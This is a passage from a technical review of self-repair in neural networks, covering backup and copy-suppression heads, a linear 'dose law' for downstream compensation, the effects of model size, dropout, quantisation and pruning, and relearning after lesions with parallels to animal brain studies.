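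Neuron 7088 in layer 38 of Gemma raises the scores of words such as "wrong". In the intact model, replacing its activation on true statements raised the margin by 1.42, so its contribution was −1.42. With the two core neurons at a dose of −1, replacing this later neuron's activation lowered the margin from 1.55 to 1.08, so its contribution became +0.47.

### The dose law and how well it fits

Ahmad and colleagues found that, for doses between +1 and −1, contributions roughly follow a straight line:

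contribution = own + slope × dose

At a dose of 0, the core has the same activation on both statements, so it carries no information about which is true. "Own" is therefore what the component contributes from other information. The slope measures how much the component's contribution depends on the core. A component with a negative slope is called a counterweight because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. A component with a positive slope is called a relay.

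They applied the law to 81 directions downstream of the core, which they had picked from the weights alone. Most were single neurons. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the directions, and negative for 52 of those 68. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

They fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the responses at +½ and −½. The predictions were typically off by about 9% of a direction's range and explained between 65% (Mistral) and 91% (Llama) of the variance. For Mistral, the law needed separate "own" values for true and false statements. With a single value, its predictions were worse than guessing each direction's average.

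The test does not specifically support a straight line, because the new doses lay between the old ones. Joining neighbouring measurements with line segments, which assumes no overall law, gave about a quarter of the straight line's squared error, and a quadratic curve gave about a sixth, so the responses bend slightly. Below a dose of −1, most of them level off, and only ten of the 68 directions continued to follow their straight lines.

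An average response that follows a straight line can also hide switches. Suppose that on each pair of statements a backup's contribution jumps from 0 to 1 once the dose falls below some threshold, and that the thresholds are spread evenly between +1 and −1. Its average contribution at doses of +1, +½, 0, −½ and −1 would be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. These averages form a straight line, although the backup does not respond proportionally on any single pair. The published fits use averages over hundreds of pairs, so they rule out a switch at one common threshold but not switches at different thresholds.

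Gong and colleagues scaled down the name movers in GPT-2 small in four steps, and the backup heads' outputs grew by almost the same amount at each step, which is consistent with the law. These results are also averages, but they come from another laboratory that used a different task and a different way of weakening the first component.

If the slopes are fixed properties of a trained network, they should be predictable from the weights. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the vector the core writes matches the vectors each later direction reads, compared with 2,000 random readers in the same layer. Directions with closer matches tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 in Llama to 0.82 in Gemma, but the match cannot predict a slope's sign. It also predicts the size of a direction's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts slope size, with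 correlations from 0.68 to 0.86.

The response does not depend on instruction training either, since the main counterweights also responded in each model before that training. This supports the claim that the connections exist before ablation, but it does not yet support the claim that the components they lead to oppose the right answer.

### A negative slope can belong to a backup

In the intact network the dose is +1, so a component's contribution is own + slope. Three imaginary components with the same slope behave very differently:

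| Component | Own | Slope | Intact (dose +1) | Core neutral (dose 0) | Core swapped (dose −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dormant backup | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Active helper | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The suppressor, the backup and the helper all meet Ahmad and colleagues' definition of a counterweight, and all three lie exactly on a line. The suppressor opposes the right answer in the intact network and contributes nothing when the core is neutral. The backup contributes nothing in the intact network and supports the answer when the core is neutral. The helper supports the answer throughout, and does so more strongly after the lesion. An experimenter therefore cannot tell from a negative slope which of the three they have found.

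The suppressor also supports the right answer once the core is swapped, because the core now favours the wrong answer and the suppressor still opposes the core. Even a large change of sign at negative doses is therefore weak evidence that a component has taken over a function. The component's contribution at a dose of 0 is more informative, because any support there must come from information that did not pass through the core.

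The paper's appendices list own and slope for every direction with a reliable slope, so it is possible to calculate what each one does in the intact model, averaged over true and false statements. If we count anything within 0.005 logits of zero as silent, 32 of the 52 counterweights oppose the right answer, 14 are silent and 6 already support it. Each type has clear examples:

| Direction | Own | Slope | Intact | Core neutral |
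|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 27, neuron 13033 | −1.790 | −1.162 | −2.952 | −1.790 |
| Llama, layer 21, neuron 4049 | 0.000 | −0.011 | −0.011 | 0.000 |
| Mistral, layer 24, neuron 4907 | 0.095 | −0.093 | 0.002 | 0.095 |
| Mistral, layer 22, a direction in head 20 | 0.302 | −0.083 | 0.219 | 0.302 |

The Llama neuron is a very weak but almost pure suppressor. The Mistral neuron looks like a dormant backup, unless its average is near zero because opposite contributions on true and false statements cancel out. The direction in Mistral's head 20 is an active helper.

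Standing opposition still describes most of the strong responses. The 32 opponents account for over 99% of the summed negative slopes in Gemma and Qwen, about 79% in Mistral and about 67% in Llama, where all the slopes are small. For the directions tested, this explanation is therefore close to right in Gemma and Qwen but incomplete in Mistral and Llama. The proportions might differ among other components, because the researchers chose only directions that write words about truth or falsity.

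It is less clear what these directions are opposing. Of the 32 opponents, 28 still oppose the right answer by more than 0.005 logits when the core is neutral. The Qwen neuron retains about 61% of its opposition, so most of that opposition must be a response to something other than the core. Ahmad and colleagues could calculate the share of the intact contribution that came through the core for 47 directions, including some relays, and the median was 39%. They suggest that counterweights may respond to many components at once, in which case neutralising one or two neurons would release only part of the opposition.

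### The same problem in GPT-2 small

For the Mary-and-John task, Ahmad and colleagues used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and tested ten heads in the next two layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had the steepest slope, −0.886, seven times the next steepest. Two of the other heads, 10.1 and 10.6, hardly responded, although both are on the original list of backup heads.

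The tenth head, 11.10, had a curved response because much of the core's influence reaches it through 10.7. Adding 10.7 to the core, which stopped 10.7 from responding freely, made the curve nearly straight and almost quadrupled the slope. This fits the earlier finding that the two heads back each other up in suppression.

From these results, Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backup is the release of a coupling already active in the intact model. But their table for GPT-2 small lists only slopes, so it does not show which of the seven heads oppose the right name in the intact model. Other measurements suggest that only some of them do. Head 10.0 is one of the original name movers and contributes strongly to the right name in the intact model, yet it has a slope of −0.055 and counts as a counterweight. Heads 11.2 and 10.2 both have reliable negative slopes, but in Vaidyanathan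 and colleagues' measurements of the intact model, head 11.2 lowered the score and head 10.2 raised it slightly.

McDougall and colleagues also separate the two groups. They found that several backup heads have no large negative effect in the intact model but begin to contribute after the ablation, and they attribute this to a mechanism qualitatively different from copy suppression.

The dose law also provides an argument against released opposition as the whole explanation. Zero and mean ablation write the same value whichever answer is right. Ahmad and colleagues show that, if the law holds, such an ablation can remove a component's opposition but cannot turn it into support, so any support that appears must come from information that reached the component by another route. When Gong and colleagues zeroed the name movers, the combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads, which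 was already positive, nearly tripled. Removing opposition from individual heads may explain part of this rise, but it could not take a head above zero. Head 10.6 already contributed slightly to the right name, so its gain was extra support rather than weaker opposition.

Rerouting and a fixed negative slope are therefore compatible. If a "done" signal keeps a later head quiet, it already does so in the intact network, and weakening it makes the head contribute more. In the equation request × (1 − done), "own" is the request and the slope is the negative of the request. On the rerouting account, ablation releases a head that can do the job, while on the standing-opposition account, it releases the answer from a head that was working against it.

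Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their account could not explain a component that has almost no connection to the core in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation. They call this genuine gating and say their results do not rule it out.

### Unnatural states

Both accounts assume that the response to an ablation reveals something about normal operation. Rushing and Nanda explain why it might not. An ablation can create a combination of activations that no input could produce. Training never required the network to respond sensibly to such a combination, so the response may be erratic, and some erratic responses will happen to favor the right answer. Rushing and Nanda began by assuming that models repaired themselves intentionally, but became more cautious after finding that rescaling alone could restore part of a lost contribution. They suspect that other cases of repair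 may have equally uninteresting causes.

Ordinary ablations can push a component outside its normal range on the dose scale. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation amounts to a dose close to 0 for a typical pair of sentences, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of pairs for head 9.6 and 8% for head 9.9. Mean ablation of the core neurons in the larger models reached doses of up to 5.1 in magnitude. Such large doses occur when a component's activations on the two prompts are almost equal, so that even a small shift is many times the difference between them. Since most responses level off outside the normal range, these pairs could distort an average.

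The artefact account explains the results at small doses less well. Between +1 and −1, the core's activation lies between two values it takes on real statements, and later directions already respond at +½. If only extreme states caused these responses, they should appear only at extreme doses. Rescaling cannot explain the results either, because many of these directions changed sign, and dividing every contribution by a positive number cannot turn opposition into support.

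Even when one neuron's value is normal, the state of the whole network may not be. At a dose of −1, the core indicates that a statement is false while the rest of the network still processes a true one, a conflict that may never occur in ordinary use. To test a second kind of disturbance, Ahmad and colleagues trained a change to the outputs of every layer that pushed the verdict towards the wrong answer. They compared 31 directions that were silent or opposed the verdict in the intact models. Of these, 15 began to support it on both true and false statements under the swap, under the trained change and under the two combined. The response is therefore not peculiar to the swap, but unusual states could still explain it because the trained change produces them too.

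The best evidence against the artefact account comes from runs with no ablation. If backup heads move names on ordinary text, as Rushing and Nanda observed, then at least that behaviour is part of normal operation. This does not show how much that behaviour contributes to the repair after an ablation.

### Experiments that would decide

An experimenter could distinguish a suppressor from a backup by reporting each component's slope and its contribution to each of the two answers at +1 and at 0. Opposition at +1 that disappears at 0 would indicate released opposition, whereas no contribution at +1 followed by support at 0 would indicate rerouting. For GPT-2 small, this would only require publishing the ten heads' intact contributions together with their slopes.

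Doses above +1 would provide a second test, which Ahmad and colleagues did not run. At a dose of +2, the suppressor in the table of imaginary components should oppose the answer twice as strongly, with a contribution of −2. The dormant backup should stay near 0 rather than fall to −1, as a straight line would predict, because a head that is quiet because it does not attend to the right name cannot attend to it any less. A response that flattened at +1 would therefore favour a backup, and one that kept falling would favour a suppressor.

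To test for hidden switches, the experimenter would plot the responses for each pair of prompts separately, using many small steps. If the pairs jumped at different doses, the straight average would be misleading. To test whether the component itself changes, the experimenter could hold its activation at the intact value while changing the core. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether a later direction contributes more because its own activation changes or because components after it use the same activation differently. Holding the activation fixed would remove the response only in the first case.

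The artefact account can be tested without overwriting the core. The core responds only weakly to some ordinary prompts, and the experimenter could compare these with prompts of similar difficulty to which it responds strongly. If the later component's activation differs between the two groups as the dose experiment would lead us to expect, its response is part of the network's normal operation. If its activation changes only when someone overwrites the core, the repair may be weak evidence about how the intact network works.

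## When self-repair occurs and when it fails

After lesions to the name movers in GPT-2 small and the middle layers of Chinchilla 7B, the rest of the network restored most of the loss. In other experiments, it restored a third or less. The depth of the lesion explains some of this variation. Training, model size, architecture, task and the kind of damage may explain more, but the evidence is much stronger for some of these factors than for others.

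### Training with and without dropout

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, the random silencing of features during training. If training silenced a name-copying component 10% of the time, a network with only one such component would be unable to copy the name on one pass in ten. With two components silenced independently, it would fail on one pass in a hundred, so training would favour weights that provide the second. However, real dropout acts on individual features and on most passes would weaken a head's output rather than remove it, so backups for whole heads would have to be a side effect.

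McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without dropout or any related method that randomly skips whole layers. They say this disproves the dropout hypothesis. Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair in Llama models, and *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes that the developers of LLaMA do not report using dropout.

These results show that dropout is not necessary for self-repair, but a network trained with dropout might still develop more backup heads, or stronger ones. Comparing GPT-2 small with Chinchilla 7B cannot settle whether it does, because the two models also differ in size and training data, and the researchers used different tasks and lesions.

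If dropout is not the cause, self-repair is puzzling, because no layer ever goes missing in normal use. McGrath and colleagues remark that the ability therefore looks like a waste of parameters. They suggest that it helps during training. If a weight update occasionally breaks a component, the loss would rise less in a network whose other layers can compensate, so training would favour such networks. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is only a conjecture. They also mention that others have suggested superposition as an explanation, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions and the features overlap.

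Released suppression needs no such explanation, because suppressing heads already have a use in the intact network, so the conjecture is needed mainly for backup heads that add support of their own. Researchers could test it by searching a model's training checkpoints for components that suddenly stop working, then checking whether backups for them develop afterwards.

A controlled test of dropout's effect on self-repair would train otherwise identical models with different amounts of dropout and compare their self-repair. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* trained BERT and two sizes of Pythia with dropout rates of 0, 10% and 30%, and also tried dropout in only the first part of training. The models without any dropout performed best. They were also easier to edit, as we would expect if they had fewer backups to counteract a change, but editing can be easier for other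 reasons, so this is at most weak evidence that they had fewer backups. The researchers released their models, so someone could run the test by removing heads with equal direct effects from each model and measuring the repair.

Fine-tuning can also change self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that the self-repair of name mover 9.9 grew roughly linearly during further training on the Mary-and-John task, until it changed abruptly. The researchers suggest that dropout and a general strengthening of the circuit added backup heads, but they did not test this. Alternatively, the head itself may have become more important. If its direct effect rose from 1 logit to 2 and the network always restored half of it, self-repair would rise from 0.5 to 1 without any new backup heads.

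### Model size

The best evidence on size comes from Gupta and colleagues, who compared six Pythia models ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. These models suit the comparison because their developers trained them all on the same text in the same order. All six choose the right name on at least 99% of the Mary-and-John sentences, and their average logit differences are similar.

Gupta and colleagues removed heads in order of importance and compared the models at the point where the lost direct contribution was 0.5 logits. Removing the same number of heads from each model would have been unfair, because the ten strongest name-copying heads contribute about 1.3 logits in one model and 3.7 in another. Where no whole number of heads gave exactly 0.5, the researchers interpolated. If three heads contributed 0.4 and four contributed 0.6, for example, they would take the value halfway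 between the two results.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, intact | 4.31 | 4.32 |
| Opposition from copy-suppression heads, intact | 1.1 (25%) | 0.2 (5%) |
| Direct contribution removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of the loss left after suppression eases | 27% | Nearly 90% |
| Final change in logit difference | +0.05 | −0.38 |

The smallest model restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. The largest restored about 0.12, so roughly three quarters of the loss reached the output.

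Much of the gap comes from the copy-suppression heads. A lesion can only reduce suppression that already exists, and the 12B model has less than a fifth as much of it as the 410M model. Gupta and colleagues applied the final unembedding to the residual stream after each layer to see how the prediction develops. In the four smaller models, the correct name's lead rose above its final value and then fell back, while in the two largest it was highest at the output. They suggest that small models may overshoot and rely on suppression to correct the excess, while large models build the answer more accurately in the first place.

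Suppression and overshoot broadly developed together in training checkpoints from four of the models, which is consistent with this. But nobody intervened on either one, so we can't tell from the checkpoints whether one caused the other. The overshoot also depends on the choice of score. When Gupta and colleagues compared the right name with the average of the whole vocabulary instead of the wrong name, the right name's lead peaked at the last layer in all six models.

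Other attention heads also restore less after a lesion in large models. To measure this, Gupta and colleagues chose the lesions using one set of sentences and tested them on 2,000 new ones. The losses were about 0.8 logits in every model. They then repeated the lesions while holding the main backup heads' outputs at their values from the intact model.

| Model | Share of loss restored | Release of suppression | Net response of other heads | Extra loss when backup heads are held | Heads held |
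|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 108% | 0.583 | 0.171 | 0.145 | 9 |
| 1B | 128% | −0.045 | 1.106 | 0.101 | 1 |
| 1.4B | 104% | 0.003 | 0.754 | 0.381 | 14 |
| 2.8B | 46% | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.840 | 19 |
| 6.9B | 32% | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.114 | 32 |
| 12B | 32% | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.297 | 34 |

Repair declines unevenly with model size. The three smaller models restored the whole loss and the three larger ones restored less than half, with most of the drop between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The release of suppression also varies unevenly with size. It was close to zero in the 1B and 1.4B models, where other heads accounted for nearly all the repair. From 2.8B upwards, those other heads compensated for only about a tenth of the loss that remained after the release.

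The backup heads in the larger models still respond, however. Holding them at their pre-ablation outputs worsened the damage in every model, most of all at 2.8B. In the 12B model, 34 heads are needed to account for 90% of the positive response, compared with one in the 1B model. Nobody has tested whether opposing changes in so many heads partly cancel out.

In the 1B model, one form of repair can hide another. The single main backup head seems to account for most of the repair, yet holding it fixed lowered the logit difference by only 0.10, leaving it above its intact value. When the researchers also held the two copy-suppression heads fixed, the damage rose to 0.815 logits, slightly more than the original loss. The backup head probably restores the right name, so the copy-suppression heads keep suppressing it. When the backup head is held fixed, the name is missing and they suppress less.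 Each mechanism can therefore compensate for the absence of the other, so the size of a head's response does not show how much would be lost without it.

As a check, Gupta and colleagues ran a similar comparison in four models from a separate family, OPT, with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The release of suppression again offset a smaller share of the loss in larger models, and in the largest model the suppressors suppressed the right name slightly more after the lesion. This supports the finding about release, but it does not establish that total repair also falls with size, because the comparison leaves out how other components respond.

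All of this evidence comes from one task, copying a name in sentences built from templates, and from one trained model of each size. The published error ranges describe variation between sentences, so they don't show how much separately trained models of the same size would differ. The researchers also counted two copy-suppression heads in every Pythia model, although the number of name-copying heads they identified rose from 98 in the smallest to 389 in the largest. If large models spread suppression over more heads, some of the release from suppression will be counted as the response of other heads, which would change the explanation for the repair but not its total amount.

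Size alone does not determine how much a network restores after ablation. Chinchilla 7B restored about 70% of the loss in its middle layers, while Pythia-6.9B restored 32%. The Chinchilla experiment differed in that it removed whole layers, used factual prompts and tracked a single logit, any of which could have affected the result. The Pythia results do not show that large language models lack self-repair.

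### Architecture and task

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) found that the importance of individual heads varies greatly between vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The researchers showed five of these models pictures of familiar objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. When asked "What color is a strawberry usually?", the models often answered "blue" instead of "red". The researchers studied the cases in which a model correctly gave the usual colour in response to this question and the visible colour when asked about the picture itself.

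To find the heads responsible, the researchers copied each head's output from a run with one question into a run with the other. A small group of heads in each model moved the answer strongly towards or away from the usual colour. The researchers then set these heads to zero at the final token, all together and one at a time, and counted how often the answer changed from the usual colour to the visible one.

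| | Qwen-VL 7B | PaliGemma 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the group | 21 | 8 |
| Answers flipped by removing the group | 68.4% | 95.9% |
| Answers flipped by the most effective single head | 9.4% | 58.7% |
| Group-flipped answers that no single head could flip | 85.5% | 35.3% |

In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the answers that flipped when the whole group of heads was lesioned stayed the same no matter which single head was lesioned. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%. Lietzow and colleagues describe these unchanged answers as compensated and conclude that the amount of redundancy depends on architecture.

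Neither conclusion follows from these figures alone. An answer flips only when the lead of the right colour falls below zero, so heads that simply add their contributions can produce the same pattern. If 21 heads each contribute 0.2 logits to a lead of 2, removing one leaves 1.8 and removing all of them leaves −2.2. Removing any one head does not flip the answer, even though no head is redundant or responds to the loss of another. In the experiment, removing single heads reduced the lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, which fits a distributed function. The researchers did not measure whether the remaining heads changed.

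The comparison also mixes architecture with size, and size could explain much of the difference between 85.5% and 35.3%. In the Qwen-VL family, the most effective single head flipped 41.1% of answers in the 3B model and 9.4% in the 7B model. In PaliGemma, the figure fell from 58.7% at 3B to 18.1% at 10B. Both drops are larger than the difference between the two 3B models. Architecture may still matter, because the most effective head in LLaVA-NeXT flipped 26.2% of answers, compared with 9.4% in the Qwen-VL model of about the same size (7 billion parameters).

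Larger Pythia models restored less of a loss of a given size, but removing one head from a larger vision-language model changed fewer answers. Both trends could hold in the same network if it spreads a function over more heads, so that each head contributes less to begin with.

There is less evidence about which tasks are repaired. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that induction heads and previous-token heads are not repaired, but they gave no figures, and their measure is poorly suited to heads that act through later components. Their impression is a reason to test these heads, but not evidence of a general difference between tasks.

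### Low precision and pruning

Engineers deliberately damage networks so that they need less memory and computation. Besides pruning, they use quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small number of values. When Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten attention heads in Pythia-410M poorly, the rest of the network compensated for much of the damage.

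To compare model sizes, they rounded the weights of name-copying heads to 15 possible values per output channel, this time choosing the spacing to keep errors small. They left the rest of the network unchanged and picked the number of heads that brought the lost contribution closest to 0.5 logits. The share of the lost contribution that reached the output was 55% in Pythia-410M and 91% in Pythia-12B, though it did not rise steadily between those sizes. In the OPT family, it rose from 41% in the smallest model to 98% in the largest. These figures include every form of repair, so they are better evidence for the effect of size in OPT than the figures for suppression alone.

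Rounding seems to leave more damage than removal for the same loss of direct contribution. Removing 0.5 logits' worth of heads left no damage in Pythia-410M and about three quarters of the damage in Pythia-12B. Rounding may leave more because a rounded head also writes small errors into the residual stream, which can disturb later components in ways a silent head would not. The comparison is approximate because the losses under rounding were not exactly 0.5 logits. Two of the Pythia models never reached that loss, even with 170 heads rounded in one of them.

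Pruning is a harder test because it can remove the backups along with the heads they would replace. Gupta and colleagues switched off half of the heads in each model but always spared the copy-suppression heads. With random choices of heads, average repair was close to zero and showed no clear trend with model size. With choices that happened to include many of the ten strongest name-copying heads, repair was positive but decreased as models grew. They tried only three choices of each kind per model, but the results suggest that a network's tolerance of a small lesion is a poor predictor of its tolerance of widespread damage.

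Both experiments were simulations on a single task, and both protected the copy-suppression heads. Ordinary compression affects all parts of a network, including those that would otherwise repair the damage.

### Disturbances of the same size

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* uses size-matched controls to help show whether a network can replace what a component computed or tolerates its loss only because the disturbance is small. MambaVision image classifiers combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which read the patches of an image in sequence and carry information forward.

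Mean ablation of a block adds a vector to the residual stream equal to the block's average output minus its actual output. For the control, the researchers left the block intact and added the same vector with its entries shuffled. Shuffling (3, 0, −4), for example, might give (−4, 3, 0). Both vectors have length 5, but the shuffled one is no longer related to what the block computed. The researchers ran every test on 50,000 images.

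When the researchers tested several blocks together, they shuffled the vectors of neighbouring blocks in the same order, so two vectors that pointed the same way before shuffling still did afterwards. This matters because aligned disturbances add up. The figures below are for the smallest model, whose intact accuracy is 82.2%.

| Blocks affected | Accuracy lost, ablation | Accuracy lost, shuffled control | Ablation, relative to sum of single losses | Control, relative to sum of single losses |
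|---|---|---|---|---|
| One block, on average | 0.34 points | 0.35 points | | |
| All six Mamba blocks | 3.9 points | 1.8 points | 3.7 times | 1.6 times |
| All six attention blocks | 20.6 points | 7.8 points | 7.0 times | 2.5 times |

Removing a single block's content did no more damage than a meaningless disturbance of the same size. The largest drop from removing a block was 1.13 points of accuracy, and the shuffled control for that block caused a drop of 1.29 points. Ranking blocks by ablation damage would have made this block look the most important, when it mainly occupies the most sensitive position. In DeiT-Small, an image classifier with only attention layers, ablating one layer reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than its control did, which shows that the comparison can detect content when it matters.

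The group lesions show that the content of the blocks is needed. Removing all the blocks of one type did far more damage than the controls, and much more than would be expected from the damage caused by removing single blocks. The two larger MambaVision models gave the same result. The most natural explanation is that blocks of the same type carry overlapping information, so any one of them can be removed while the others remain.

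The effect mostly disappears for pairs of blocks. The researchers repeated the control on the four pairs with the strongest interactions, and ablation compounded significantly more than the shuffled disturbances in only one of them. When removing two components does more damage than expected, the extra damage may therefore come from the combined effect of two aligned disturbances.

The researchers describe the group result as compensation, but it does not show that any block changed what it did, since fixed duplicates would give the same accuracies. The effects of block type and position are also hard to separate in these models, because the Mamba blocks always come before the attention blocks within a stage. The main lesson for studies of language models is that a small loss, or even an unexpectedly large joint loss, means little unless it is compared with the effect of a disturbance of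 the same size.

### Recovery from corrupted inputs

Networks can also recover when the damage is in the input. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained two small attention-only transformers to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. They then replaced or blanked out some of the numbers and asked for the same continuation. The networks had seen only undamaged sequences in training, but the larger one still gave the right answer about half the time with 40% of the numbers corrupted.

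Robustness to corrupted input is different from self-repair, as Garg and Beck point out. If someone replaces the 6 in the sequence with 931, the remaining numbers are still enough to infer that 12 comes next. The redundancy is in the input and the network is intact, whereas a lesion removes part of the network and leaves the input complete. If only one head in a network could infer the rule from any two neighbouring numbers, the network might handle corrupted sequences well but fail completely without that head.

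To trace the recovery, Garg and Beck replaced activations in the corrupted run with those from a clean run. In the first layer of the larger network, replacing them at a corrupted position changed the answer's score about 20 times as much as at a clean position. By the fourth or fifth layer, clean positions had the larger effect, and in the late layers almost all of the effect came from the final position, where the network makes its prediction. In successful cases, the final position's activations also stayed close to those of the clean run. The information therefore moves from damaged positions to intact ones across the layers.

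Garg and Beck removed four, six or all eight attention heads from one layer of a network while it processed corrupted sequences. Accuracy changed little, so recovery does not seem to depend on the heads of any one layer. But they averaged the result over the ten layers they tested, which could hide a layer where removing heads did much more harm. They also did not measure whether heads in other layers changed their contributions.

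Training on damaged inputs made the networks far more tolerant of them. After fine-tuning on sequences with half the numbers corrupted, the larger network reached 50% accuracy with 90% of the numbers corrupted and lost almost no accuracy on clean sequences. Fine-tuning with 90% corruption, however, reduced clean accuracy to 60%. The dropout hypothesis rests on similar reasoning, that a network trained with a kind of damage learns to withstand it. As in the dropout results, though, some tolerance was present without such training. These experiments do not test whether training on corrupted inputs also helps a network survive the loss of its own components.

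### Strength of the evidence

| Condition | Finding | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training without dropout | Self-repair still occurs | Strong that dropout is unnecessary; weak on whether it has any influence |
| Fine-tuning on the task | Self-repair of one name mover grows | Weak: one head, which may itself have become more important |
| Larger model | The network restores a smaller share of a matched loss | Moderate: two model families, but one task and one training run per size |
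| Different architecture | Single heads matter more in some vision-language models than in others | Weak for self-repair: size also differs, and nobody measured a response |
| Induction and previous-token heads | Reportedly no repair | Very weak: an impression without figures |
| Rounded weights | Partial repair, less in larger models | Moderate: two model families, but simulated and limited to one task |
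| Half of all heads removed | Little or no average repair when the choice is random | Weak: three random choices per model |
| Whole groups of blocks removed | Much more damage than disturbances of the same size | Strong in MambaVision, but fixed redundancy would also explain it |
| Corrupted input | Recovery without training on damaged inputs | Moderate in small networks, but not evidence of repair after a lesion |

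## Relearning after damage, and compensation in brains

A language model with fixed weights can compensate for a lesion only within a single run. If training resumes after the lesion, the weights can change and the network may relearn what it lost. An experimenter can easily separate these two kinds of recovery in an artificial network by testing it before any retraining. Brains never stop changing their connections, so in animals the main clue is how quickly function returns. Recovery within a fraction of a second is probably too fast for learning, while recovery over weeks could involve both kinds.

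### Retraining damaged networks

In 1986 Hinton and Sejnowski trained a small network to link 20 written words to their meanings, then damaged its connections. The network relearned the words faster than it had first learned them. When they retrained it on only 18 of the words, it also improved on the other two. This improvement suggests that the words shared connections rather than each having its own, so correcting a connection for some words partly corrected it for the rest.

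Plaut used a similar network in 1996 to study rehabilitation after brain damage. The location of the lesion strongly affected how much the network relearned and how far the improvement spread to words left out of the retraining. Retraining on words with unusual meanings for their category helped the other words more than retraining on typical words did.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied where a removed concept returns in a language model. They fine-tuned three small models to label the names of people, places and organisations. They then ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, switched off the top half and resumed training. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a model misses names or assigns wrong labels. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

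| Model and neurons removed | Intact | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all of its ability after pruning and regained most of it in two epochs of retraining. But the original fine-tuning took only three epochs, so the model may have learned the task afresh rather than recovered something that survived the pruning. An experimenter could check this by pruning half the neurons of a model that had never learned the task and training it for two epochs.

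The DistilGPT2 results are harder to interpret. Removing random neurons did over four times as much damage as removing those that responded most to place names, so the neurons most responsive to a concept were not the ones that mattered most to the model's performance. Lo and colleagues say this is to be expected because random neurons are unlikely to capture coherent concepts, but if so, removing them should do less damage. The rise above the original score probably comes from the extra training.

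After retraining, the representation of place names seemed to have moved to earlier layers. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the neurons that ranked highly for place names fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. In GPT-2, these neurons ended up spread fairly evenly across the layers.

This evidence for a move is weaker than it looks because the measure ranks neurons against each other. If an experimenter removes the highest-ranked neurons, the others move up even if their responses stay the same. The published figures for DistilGPT2 also conflict: the last layer of the intact model has a 26% share in the table for concept pruning but 7% in the table for random pruning, although both should describe nearly the same model. If the columns of the second table are in the wrong order, random pruning produced almost the same shift between layers as concept pruning,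 which would mean the shift has little to do with the concept.

Individual neurons provide more direct evidence of relearning. Neuron 4148 in layer 5 of DistilBERT originally responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, its top five words included the place-related words "Palestinian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus". After eight, two other place-related words, "Maltese" and "Malaysian", ranked first, but "Bronze" and "Egyptian" had returned to the top five.

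Lo and colleagues suggest that the neurons that relearned a concept were already "primed" because they had responded to related words before the lesion. They caution that this link is uncertain, since most neurons in DistilGPT2 responded to similar words before and after the lesion, whether or not they had relearned place names.

A function can also return to its original components. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* damaged the name-copying circuit in a language model by fine-tuning it on corrupted data, and retraining on clean data restored the original mechanism. Recovery may differ after pruning because pruning removes the original neurons, whereas corrupted data alters the relevant heads but leaves them in place.

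### A second lesion after recovery

To test whether the retrained model depends on the neurons that seem to have replaced the removed ones, an experimenter would have to remove those neurons as well and see whether performance falls again. A neuron's high activation on place names does not show that the model depends on it.

*Optogenetically stimulating intact rat corticospinal tract post-stroke restores motor control* (2017) studied rats that had regained some ability to grasp after a stroke. Nerve fibres from the undamaged side of the brain had grown new connections. When the researchers used light to silence these fibres, the rats' grasping became worse again, but silencing the same region did not affect grasping in rats that had not had a stroke. Similarly, ablating backup head 10.2 in GPT-2 small does much more damage once the name mover heads have been ablated, although the backup head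 needed no new connections.

*Functional reorganisation and recovery following cortical lesions* (2018), a preliminary study, made two lesions in the frontal cortex of macaques. After a lesion on the left, the monkeys did worse at matching a picture to one they had seen earlier. They improved after about eight weeks, and activity in different frontal regions became correlated again. After a second lesion on the right, their performance recovered only weakly and the correlations did not recover. The right side may therefore have supported the first recovery. But the second lesion also left the monkeys with less frontal cortex, which could have limited recovery even if the right side had no special role in it.

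### Lashley's rats

The idea that a brain function might have no single location is much older than these experiments. In the 1920s, the psychologist Karl Lashley taught rats to run mazes and removed different amounts of cortex from different places. The rats made more errors the more cortex he removed, a relationship he called mass action. Which part he removed seemed to matter little, so he concluded that the parts of a region could stand in for one another, which he called equipotentiality.

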